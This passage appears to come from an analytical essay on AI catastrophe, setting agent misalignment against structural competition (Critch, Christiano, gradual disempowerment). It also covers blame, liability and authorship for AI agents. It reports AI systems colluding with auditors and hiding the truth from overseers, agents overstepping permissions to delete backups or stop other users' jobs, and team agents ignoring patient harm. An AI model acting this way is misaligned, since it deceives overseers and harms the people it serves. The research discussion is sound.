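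At first people benefit greatly from this, because the companies sell them plentiful goods at very low prices. But the companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators can no longer trace their transactions. Board members can't tell whether their own companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it. Courts can't help, because they judge competition cases by whether consumers benefit, and consumers do. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the factories too much to stop them. The companies keep producing and use up farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen.

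Critch retold the story with some of the steps changed. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies, so stricter countries relax theirs. Humanity still dies out. Critch called the shared pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to play out regardless of which agents carry out which steps. An everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them stops at a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. In the production web, competition keeps the process on course. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the concept, explained that these processes are better understood through roles such as producer and consumer than through the choices of particular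 firms.

Critch didn't claim that the agents' aims are irrelevant. He compared the two ways of describing the disaster to chemistry and biology, which can both describe the same body. But the two descriptions suggest different remedies. Focusing on the agents suggests giving every AI system a strong preference against pushing people aside, while focusing on the process suggests reducing the pressure to compete. Critch thought both remedies were arguably necessary.

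Retelling the story makes the idea clear but is weak evidence that the process is robust, since the same author chose all the endings.

### The reply from Christiano and Kosoy

The alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Paul Christiano both replied that the companies' management assistants were misaligned in the ordinary sense, because they didn't do what their owners wanted, and that this was enough to explain the disaster. Kosoy accepted that having many AI systems could raise further problems, since systems that serve different users faithfully might still ruin a shared resource. But Kosoy didn't find those problems in Critch's story.

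Christiano asked what a well-aligned company would do at each step. It would automate, trade and produce efficiently, as in the story, but it would do so for its shareholders. Because they need to breathe, its software would work as hard to secure oxygen, if it were running out, as it had to secure electricity. If all the companies were heading for a disaster that none of them wanted, a loyal automated chief executive would tell the board. Christiano also noticed that Critch had described the companies' true objectives as opaque products of training, and so seemed to concede that the companies were misaligned.

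Critch's story also needs companies that care about people to lose out to companies that care only about growth. Christiano thought this would happen far too slowly to matter. Suppose that everyone else reinvests 99% of their income and one investor reinvests 95%, spending the rest on human needs. Christiano estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, this investor's share of it would have fallen by about half. The simplest model gives an even smaller loss. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share reinvested, the investor's fortune grows by a factor of

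10,000^(0.95/0.99) ≈ 6,900

so the investor's share of the economy falls by only 31%, and the investor is still thousands of times richer than before.

Another commenter objected that real companies aim to raise the value of their shares, not to benefit their shareholders, and that a company can do this by polluting the town where its shareholders live. This is a good point about companies, but it only partly supports Critch. If software harms shareholders while raising the share price because the board told it to, the software is following its instructions and the board is at fault. If the board wanted something else, Christiano's diagnosis is right.

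Christiano then published a similar story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, in which the AI systems try to make the world look good to the people judging them. In one early incident, a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. People fix each fault they find, until the systems are capable enough to control what people see. Competition still explains why people keep using the systems, but the story would make no sense without the systems' aims.

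### Boards that stop checking

One of Critch's three answers was that alignment is a matter of degree. He warned against treating numbers close to 1 as if they were 1, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. The warning is sensible, but the calculation assumes that small errors compound and that nobody corrects them.

Critch also described how a fairly well-aligned company could drift. At first the automated chief executive meets regularly with the board, which corrects its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to hold fewer of them. It warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead because every other board is doing the same, though each wishes the others would stop.

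Critch's main answer was therefore that the boards had failed to bargain. Each would accept slower growth if the others did too, but nobody arranges the deal, and antitrust law may hinder it. So he thought an extra researcher would do more good by studying how companies and countries can reach such agreements than by working on alignment, which technology companies would fund anyway. He estimated at least a 10% chance that rival cultures would gradually lose control of AI through competition until humanity died out this century, and at most about a 3% chance that a single system would take over the world.

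Christiano didn't accept that the chief executive in this version was aligned, and considered software that keeps a board happy day to day while moving away from what the board really wants to be a central example of misalignment. Another commenter suggested that the disagreement might depend on how hard the meetings are. If a few people can fix the software in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned, and skipping the meetings caused most of the harm. But if the meetings take nearly as much work as building the software did, the problem was in the software from the start.

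In the booking firm's case, competition could favour a worse agent even if no owner wants one. Suppose a careful agent asks about the unread files, learns that they are backups, and keeps them, which leaves a monthly bill of about $45,000. A careless agent deletes them and gets the bill down to $39,500. If a firm has a one in 200 chance of needing its backups in any month, about 94% of the firms with careless agents won't need them within a year, and each will have saved $66,000 more than a careful rival. The careless firms are still worse off on average because of what a lost database costs, but anyone comparing firms at the end of the year will mostly see the careless ones ahead.

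Christiano could answer that an aligned agent would show its manager this calculation. The researcher Carl Shulman made a similar argument about governments. A few leading powers account for a large share of the world's economy, and they regulate companies for reasons much less serious than extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, they would warn these powers in time, and the powers would be few enough to make a deal. Shulman accepted that competition is the main reason anyone would give badly aligned systems so much freedom. That seems right, and it means that the disaster needs both competition and misalignment. Each side had identified one of these causes, and removing either would probably prevent the disaster.

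One commenter proposed a case that fits neither side well. Leaders trust military AI systems that are mostly loyal but bad at bargaining, because they have seen the systems succeed elsewhere. The systems commit their countries to automatic retaliation, which leads to a war nobody wanted. Shulman doubted that anyone would hand over such decisions completely and irreversibly to systems that incompetent. If leaders did, though, better aims would not prevent the war, since the systems would already have roughly the right ones.

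### Where lists of AI risks put the AI's aims

People who draw up lists of AI risks have to put the AI's own aims somewhere, and they have chosen different places.

| List | Main categories | Where the AI's aims come in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023 | Malicious use, AI race, organisational risks, rogue AIs | Rogue AIs |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structural risks | Misalignment |
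| International AI Safety Report, 2025 and 2026 | Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks | Loss of control, under malfunctions |

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues sorted AI risks by cause: intentional for malicious use, environmental for the race between developers, accidental for organisational failures, and "internal" for rogue AIs. An internal cause is one inside the AI system, so this list treats some AI systems as actors. It also keeps the race as a separate category, although a race could lead somebody to release a rogue system.

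Google DeepMind's list classes harm as misalignment if the AI system knows that its developer wouldn't want the result, and as a mistake if it doesn't. This is narrower than the usual meaning of misalignment. Anyone who applies the distinction has to attribute knowledge to the system, and so adopts Dennett's intentional stance. In the cloud case, an engineer could rerun the agent up to the point of deletion and ask it whether the firm would want to lose these files. An answer that they looked like backups the firm would want to keep would suggest misalignment, while an answer that they were junk would suggest a mistake. The answer might not reveal what produced the original command, but the engineer would know what to investigate.

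The same list defines structural risks as harms that arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and that could not have been prevented by changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment. This is close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, but it includes AI systems among the agents.

The International AI Safety Report, which an international group of experts writes for governments, lists loss of control under malfunctions in both its 2025 and 2026 editions. "Malfunction" is a word for devices, so the heading suggests the tool view. It fits a system that breaks down better than one that competently pursues the wrong goal. But the heading alone doesn't show that the report holds the tool view, because its discussion of loss of control also covers systems that act against the people overseeing them.

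If a list allows each risk only one heading, the production web is hard to place, because the disaster has both an internal and a structural cause. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) avoids this problem by rating each risk on several dimensions. It describes gradual loss of control as unintentional, non-linear and involving many agents, and leaves open whether the entity responsible is human or AI. This seems a better way to record such cases, though it doesn't show which cause a government should work on.

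### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a structural argument that doesn't require companies to have strange objectives. It starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on people. Someone can buy a cup of coffee, for example, mainly because somebody needs their work and pays them for it. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour.

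If AI systems do the work more cheaply, people lose that source of influence, which also weakens their deliberate control. Workers nobody needs can't achieve much by striking. A state that gets its revenue from taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and the companies can use their money to influence the state. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change, because a company that insists on close human oversight will lose to one that doesn't. The change may speed up if people expect it, since they have little reason to train for work that AI will soon do.

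Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay comfortable through investments or state payments while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people in a rich economy can't afford necessities. They think either could happen without any AI system seeking power. They conclude that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions isn't enough to prevent these outcomes, and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

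Christiano's question about shareholders applies here too. If each AI system faithfully serves an owner, then people still direct the economy, even if only a few of them do. That would be terrible for everyone else, but the danger would be a concentration of power among people. For humans to lose power altogether, the owners must also lose control of their own systems. Kulveit and colleagues expect this because AI labour will be too fast and complicated to oversee. But an owner's inability to oversee an AI system matters only if the system might do something the owner wouldn't want.

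Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the worst governments of the past were limited by their reliance on people, partly because officials and soldiers sometimes refused orders. AI systems that carried out every instruction would remove that check, while systems that refused to help suppress an election would restore some of it. So the outcome depends partly on what AI systems are willing to do, even in an account that doesn't depend on AI systems rebelling.

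The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) makes a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, where he argues that accounts like this one are technologically deterministic and leave out how people respond. They include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it. People react to what they expect, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause major social conflict before such AI exists.

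Kulveit and colleagues asked whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to resist it. They answered that resistance is hard because the pressures on economy, culture and state reinforce one another. Jedlička is right that they say much more about why resistance might fail than about how it might succeed, and Ellul's account of technique has a similar weakness. Jedlička's criticism doesn't show that resistance would succeed, since a conflict over AI could also push governments to automate faster.

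### One agent and a team of nine

Researchers can't rerun an economy with better AI systems in it, but they can rerun a small group of agents. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single agent with a team running on the same model. In one task the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. These targets conflict. The test set contains 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the program has to treat at least 27. That costs at least

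(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how far to favour safety over cost.

In the team, a manager agent divided the job among eight coding agents, which couldn't message one another. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points below that of the single agent's program. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's behaviour when working alone was thus a poor guide to its behaviour in a team.

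Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did, and when they saw that it would miss sick patients, they more often ignored the problem or treated it as another agent's job. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. When the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the gap shrank to four points.

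This evidence is good but not conclusive. A Claude model labelled the behaviour from transcripts, knowing how each run had turned out, and the researchers didn't assign the three behaviours at random. On the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. All the models tested came from Anthropic, where two of the researchers work.

Telling all eight coders that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably close the gap, and neither did having them review one another's code. Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, helped more. Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager worked most reliably.

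This may still have a structural explanation, even though on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, changing one agent shouldn't make much difference. The safety lead ran on the same model as the other coders. The researchers changed its position in the team, which fits Gilbert's emphasis on roles. The other coders were keeping to their assigned tasks rather than pursuing harm, and a developer might want that after seeing a model such as GPT-6.1 Astra overstep its instructions.

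### Agents that serve different people

All the agents in that experiment worked for the same client. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different person and had to share a resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. It compared these teams with a single coordinator agent that served everybody, using 77 scenarios and up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba.

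The teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings. In one setting, between four and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, compared with 30% for a team whose agents could message one another and 7% for a team without messages. Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16.

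The models also behaved differently in the same position. The OpenAI and Alibaba agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so about 0.6 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. A purely structural account would have trouble explaining this difference, because the budget and the messaging system were the same for all of them. Runs with such interference usually produced a better result for the group, so an agent that respects other users doesn't necessarily get the most valuable work done.

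Paliskara and colleagues tried different remedies in each setting. The results below are for Opus 5.

| Setting | Change | Result for the team | Coordinator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic with urgent patients | Tell every agent to book a same-day visit and act on what other callers report | Success rises from 70.5% to 95.3% | 84.3% |
| Code awaiting release | Tell every agent which changes matter most | Value delivered rises from 81% to about 97% | 92% |
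| Shared orders and bookings | Block checkout until the agent has read its messages | 73.1% of failed runs succeed when repeated, against 45.5% without the change | Not run on the same failed cases |

In the clinic, the agents often had the information they needed but booked the patient for a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment. Changing each agent's priorities more than closed the gap, without a new messaging system or a leader. This supports the agent framing, but the shared orders are evidence against it. An agent could pay for a group meal before another user's request had reached its context, so better intentions wouldn't have helped it honour that request. House rules against overriding other users improved the Claude teams but left them well behind the coordinator, and a change to the platform worked better than the rules.

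A third experiment separates structure from the agents' choices more cleanly. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs. Each agent's prompt contained a number, which was the same for all nine agents in some groups and different for each agent in others. Both arrangements used the same 216 prompts overall. With the model Sol, the agents chose one option 160 times under the first arrangement and 158 times under the second. Yet nine of the 24 groups with different numbers completed all eight jobs, and none of the 24 groups with a common number did. Agents that see the same number probably tend to make the same choice and interfere with one another.

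No agent needed better aims for the second arrangement to work. But it made no difference to another model, Haiku, which always chose the same option. So even here, the structure's effect depended on how the agents responded to it.

These results are hard to describe with only one of the two approaches. For the agent ordering a meal, the other agents are part of the conditions it works under, since they can change the basket at any moment. An outside observer would also see each of them pursuing something for its user. In this sense the agents are actors that together form an environment. Human traders form markets in the same way, and they still have aims even though prices constrain them.

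### What would settle the dispute

Researchers could replace the agents with better aligned ones and see whether the harm disappears. They would have to measure alignment beforehand, for instance by testing how often each agent, working alone, protects user interests that nobody has mentioned. If "better aligned" meant "doesn't contribute to the harm", the agent framing would be true by definition and the experiment couldn't test it. Christiano's reply about the automated chief executive comes close to defining alignment this way.

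They could then keep the tasks, roles and messages fixed and replace one agent, half of them, or all of them. If the harm disappeared only when all the agents were replaced, the remedy would be better agents, but no single owner could supply them all. If the harm remained even then, the structure would be its main cause. If the other agents undid the effect of each replacement, as the walkers do when one of them wanders off, the process would be robust in Critch's sense.

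None of the three experiments tested Critch's main claim, because the researchers chose the agents. In the production web, companies choose their own software and lose business if they choose badly. A better test would let simulated firms choose each month between careful and careless agents, after seeing their rivals' results. If Christiano is right, careful agents would cost little and explain the risks well enough for most firms to keep them. If Critch is right, firms would gradually drop them, even though every firm would prefer a rule requiring all of them to use careful agents. A variant that let the firms agree on such a rule would test whether the cause was a failure to bargain.

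## Whether talk of AI agents hides the people responsible

A firm that buys an error-prone AI agent and loses its data will want to know who should pay. "The agent deleted the backups" doesn't help, because it mentions no person. Critics of agent framings think people often like such sentences for that reason. *Rethinking personhood and agency* warns that people who credit AI systems with too much agency may excuse harmful outcomes by saying "the system decided".

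The critics claim that AI systems have less agency than the word "agent" suggests, and that the word helps people escape blame. Either claim could be true without the other, because people can use an accurate description as an excuse, and an exaggerated one may not change anyone's view of who is to blame.

### Agency as something people attribute

Timaite and Castelle deny that agency is a measurable property of an individual thing. They think people settle who counts as an agent by how they treat one another. They borrow a distinction from anthropology between flexibility and accountability. Flexibility means controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability means that other people can praise or blame the behaviour, and that whoever did it has rights and duties, including a duty to explain it. For example, a manager can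 ask a cashier why the till is short, and the cashier has a right to reply before losing the job.

Timaite and Castelle compared six definitions of an agent from 1990s AI research. All six included some element of flexibility, but only one included any element of accountability. They also asked whether users would blame or praise an AI agent, treat it as answerable, or exchange gifts with it. They argued that if these questions sound absurd, AI agents don't yet have agency in the social sense.

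The cloud agent lacks a cashier's standing but has a good deal of flexibility, so on this account it has roughly half of what agency requires. The account also weakens the charge it is meant to support, because if agency is only what people attribute, nobody can overstate how much of it a system has. Timaite and Castelle accept that language models are agents for the researchers who treat them as agents. Their better complaint is that companies are inconsistent when they advertise the flexibility of their products while nobody has settled who will be accountable.

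They suspect that companies gain from this, because blame can pass from the company to a model that nobody fully understands. They call it "agency washing" when a company avoids liability by blaming its agent. Air Canada made a similar argument after its website's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, saying it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay.

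### "Autonomy" and "agent"

In *Reframing AI Discourse*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2017) argued that the word "autonomy" misleads people outside the field. To engineers, a share-trading program that picks at random between two equally good companies is more autonomous than one that asks its user. Other people take the word to mean that the program has free will and interests of its own.

Johnson and Verdicchio also described "sociotechnical blindness", which is forgetting the people who fund, design, install and monitor a machine. They were criticizing a thought experiment by Steve Omohundro in which a chess-playing robot kills anyone who tries to unplug it. They replied that somebody would first have to give the robot a weapon or an arm, and software to control it. Asking who equipped the machine is a good habit, and in the cloud case it leads directly to whoever gave the agent a login that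 could delete storage.

They were too confident, however, that a machine stays within limits its programmers have specified. They pointed out that Microsoft's Twitter chatbot learned racial slurs from users but didn't learn to get into internet banking. Current agents can write and run new programs, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. People still supply the tools, but someone who gives an agent a general-purpose command line knows much less about what the agent might do than someone who fits a robot with a gun knows about the robot.

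Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, makes the more practical complaint that the word is used for very different systems. At one AI conference, one paper used "agents" for language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, and another used it for programs trained to play hide-and-seek. Bent worries that policymakers will adopt whichever definition they happen to read, and would reserve the word for systems that make measurable, lasting changes to their surroundings, pursue goals through multi-step plans, and keep an updated picture of the situation. The cloud agent meets these criteria, but a basic chatbot does not.

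Loose use of the word "agent" probably hides risks more than it hides who is responsible. A firm that buys an "agent" can't tell from the label whether it is getting a program that drafts replies or one that can delete all the firm's stored data.

### Experiments on wording and blame

In 2018 Christie's sold a portrait for $432,500 and advertised it as the work of an algorithm. The money went to Obvious, a Paris art collective. Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old whose code the collective had apparently reused, got nothing. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment based on the case. About 320 people read about an AI-generated artwork. Some read that an artist had used the AI as a tool, and others that the AI was itself an artist.

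The second description increased the responsibility people gave to the AI and to the technologist who had built the learning algorithm, and reduced the artist's. Judging from the test statistics, these shifts were about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. When participants divided $400,000 in awards or fines among the humans, the artist's share fell by about 0.6 standard deviations and the technologist's rose by about 0.5. So agent language shifted attention from one person to another. If the result carries over to the cloud case, calling the software an agent would help the manager and hurt the developer, the reverse of what Timaite and Castelle fear.

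Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, tested the fear more directly. They gave 122 students a story about "Dr. A.I.", a program whose bad medical advice put several people in hospital. In the first version, Dr. A.I. "made an error". In the second, the company had created the program, and the program generated a dangerous recommendation. Petersen and Almor concluded that the first version made students blame the company less. This result comes from a regression model that adjusts for each student's experience with AI. The company's unadjusted average rating was slightly higher in the first version, at 72 out of 100 compared with 69 in the second, so the study is weak evidence that wording protects companies. The AI's average was about 50 in both.

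People also give machines little blame when asked to divide a fixed amount. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, the average shares were about 40% for the programmer, 35% for the company, 17% for the government and 8% for the AI. Participants who saw more of a mind in the AI blamed it more and the company less. But the shares had to add up to 100%, so giving the AI more blame meant giving at least one of the others less.

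Other experiments vary what the AI does rather than how the story describes it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) used a story similar to the cloud case, in which a user asks an AI to make money and it does so by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated each party's blame separately, from 0 to 100.

| What happens | Person's blame | AI's blame |
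| --- | --- | --- |
| The person orders the hacking and the AI does it | 87 | 47 |
| The person asks for money and the AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| The AI asks for money and the person chooses hacking | 94 | 26 |

The user's blame is much lower in the second row than in the first, which seems fair, since asking for money is innocent, unlike ordering a theft. Participants still gave the user a blame rating of 50, about twice what they gave an AI that made the same request of a person.

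In a later version, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. In the case where the user had only asked for money, the user's blame fell from 50 to 28. This counts against the hope that describing machines more precisely will make it easier to see the people responsible. Adding a negligent developer to the story also lowered the user's ratings, while the AI's stayed much the same. The number of other candidates for blame in a story may affect a person's blame more than the word "agent" does.

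Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, found a similar decline for people who supervise AI. They asked 300 adults about a legal recommendation that had given too little weight to mitigating information. Participants rated the human reviewer's responsibility at an average of 5.56 out of 7 when the AI had only searched documents, 4.44 when it had drafted the recommendation, and 3.87 when it had done most of the analysis. The reviewer also had fewer chances to step in as the AI did more, so participants may have been right to hold the reviewer less responsible.

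### The responsibility gap

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes no one is responsible for what a machine does, contrary to what critics of agent talk assume. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With ordinary machines, the maker passes control to the user through the operating manual. Someone who burns down their house with a candle that works normally is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

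Machines that learn make it harder to assign responsibility this way. Matthias imagined a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that the executive misses an important meeting. The maker couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. It isn't an ordinary defect either, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors. In another of his cases, a robot dog learns to gallop to save its battery and runs into a child. Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame people for actions they couldn't sufficiently control. This still applies if the lift is called a tool, because users can be blamed for what a tool does only if they could have controlled it.

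Johnson and Verdicchio answered that the designers who gave the dog a goal of saving power and the ability to gallop should also have given it the goal of avoiding obstacles. The disagreement is about how precisely people must foresee a harm. Anyone could have predicted that a robot running around a flat might hit somebody, even though nobody could have predicted that this dog would hit this child. Similarly, a driver who speeds past a school isn't excused by not knowing which child would step into the road. Johnson and Verdicchio therefore seem to be right about the robot dog.

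Matthias also discussed moral and legal responsibility together, although the law can make people pay without blaming them. He noted that societies already spread the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. A gap in blame therefore needn't leave the victim without compensation. Matthias didn't want to excuse companies, either. The Irish Times (2023) reported his view that closing the gap means tackling firms such as Google and Apple.

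In the cloud case, three parties have a defence.

| | Defence | Reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The manager | I asked for a lower bill and never mentioned the backups | You gave an open-ended job to a system you hadn't tested, and set no limits |
| The firm | The login was an ordinary one, and our rivals use agents in the same way | You could have removed the right to delete in a few minutes |
| The developer | We can't know what each customer's files are worth | You knew that customers would set such jobs, and could have trained the model to ask before deleting |

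Each defence shows that somebody lacked full control, but not that they had no control. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, in which several people each did part of the wrong and can blame the others. Matthias's gap differs because nobody meets the conditions for blame.

There would be a true responsibility gap only if the firm had been more careful. Suppose it had tested the agent on a copy of the account, withheld permission to delete, and told it to keep every backup. Suppose also that the developer had trained the agent to ask first, and that it still destroyed the backups in a way no test anywhere had revealed. Nobody would then deserve much blame, even if we called the agent a tool, but somebody would still have to bear the loss.

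### Products and legal duties

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive largely avoids the question of whether software acts. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim has to show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes, which almost directly answers Matthias. Makers can still escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect, although member states can restrict this defence.

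The directive leaves other gaps. It lets individuals claim for injury, damaged property, and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. The child hit by the robot dog could claim, but the executive couldn't, because the directive doesn't cover a missed business opportunity on its own. The booking firm couldn't claim either, because it is a company and the backups were business data. It would have to rely on its contract with the supplier, and software contracts often limit what a supplier has to pay.

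In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law could give AI agents duties without giving them rights or making them legal persons, and that developers should design agents for high-stakes work to refuse illegal orders. This would matter a great deal if an official told an agent to falsify records. It wouldn't have saved the backups, because a firm may lawfully delete its own files.

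*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an agent's duties as promises to the user. The agent must shield the user from harm, reject false results from its tools, and repair any damage that affects other people. It serves as a proxy for its designer's intentions, while the user is finally responsible for choosing to use the whole chain of services. The cloud agent broke its promise to shield the user. But it has no money to compensate anyone, so the promise is worth something only if the designer or supplier backs it.

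Timaite and Castelle prefer licences, which a regulator can grant for a limited kind of work and then withdraw, as California has done with self-driving cars. A licence for agents that manage company data could require them to get a person's approval before permanently deleting anything. This is the only one of these proposals that would probably have prevented the loss. They oppose full legal personhood for AI agents because a company could then keep the profits while the blame fell on a program with no money.

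### Credit in mathematics

AI raises similar questions about credit and blame. By late 2026 AI systems were proving major theorems, and mathematicians disagreed about whose names belong on the papers. According to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026), thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, and Anthropic lists its model Claude as an author.

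These conventions resemble three positions on the cloud case. Crediting only humans treats the AI as a tool. Signing as a company credits the organisation, as Latour credited the air force with flying. Listing Claude as an author treats the model as an actor. Each convention should also apply to mistakes. A mathematician who takes full credit for a proof that an AI found should take full blame if it contains an error. A company that lists its model as an author can't fairly say that the model was only a tool someone else was using when a paper turns out to be wrong.

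People don't usually apply the same standard to praise and blame. Washington and Friedman (2025), in *The Double Standard of Ownership*, ran three experiments with 746 Americans. In one, a robot attacks a man who has entered its owner's garden. When the man was a neighbour with dementia, participants blamed the owner more than the robot, by about one point on a seven-point scale. When he was a criminal, they praised the robot more than the owner, by about 0.7 points. Similarly, the public may praise an AI model for a correct proof and blame the company behind it for a false one.

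Listing a model as an author might still benefit its developer. In Epstein and colleagues' experiment, describing the AI as an artist moved money from the person who used it to the person who built the algorithm. If mathematics works the same way, listing Claude as an author could shift credit to Anthropic from the mathematician who posed the problem and guided the search.

Authorship both records who did the work and names somebody who will answer for it. Many journals refuse to list AI systems as authors because an AI can't answer for the work. Computer-checked proofs leave people with less to answer for, since nobody has to vouch for a step that a program has verified. But a person still has to answer if a colleague complains that the key idea came from the colleague's own unpublished notes. A paper could state separately which system found the proof and which people answer for it.

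### Answering for an agent as an employer does

Employment law already separates who acted from who is liable. An employer is generally liable for harm that staff cause in the course of their jobs, even if the employer did nothing wrong, and the law doesn't have to treat the employee as a tool to reach that result. In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of a principal, and the principal is generally bound by what the agent does within its authority. Using the word "agent" in its legal sense therefore draws attention to a responsible person. It is consistent to say that the cloud agent deleted the backups and that people must answer for the whole loss.

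The comparison with staff is limited because an AI agent can't pay damages or lose a career. An employee can share the blame, and Washington and Friedman's participants blamed a security guard who attacked the neighbour more than they blamed the guard's employer. With an AI agent, the share an employee would have borne has to fall on people, so the firm and the developer should answer for more than an employer and a training college would. Dog owners similarly answer for bites, although everyone agrees that the dog did the biting.

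An employer can also count on most staff to worry about the consequences of a mistake. With AI agents, the firm has to supply that caution through limits and checks. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 philosophy papers on AI agents to see what they imply for software teams. When an agent adds a feature to a program, it may also decide how long the program keeps personal data, and a developer may approve the change without noticing that there was a choice to make. The paper recommends deciding in advance which choices an agent must refer to a person, keeping each change small enough to review, and recording who approved what.

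Records of approval can be unfair if the approver had no real chance to object. Epstein and colleagues describe the "moral crumple zone", in which people direct their outrage at whoever is nearest, as when a passenger shouts at a desk clerk about a cancelled flight. If the manager had clicked "approve" under a list of 4,000 file operations, the firm could have blamed the manager, even though the person who set up a login that could delete everything had more control over what happened.
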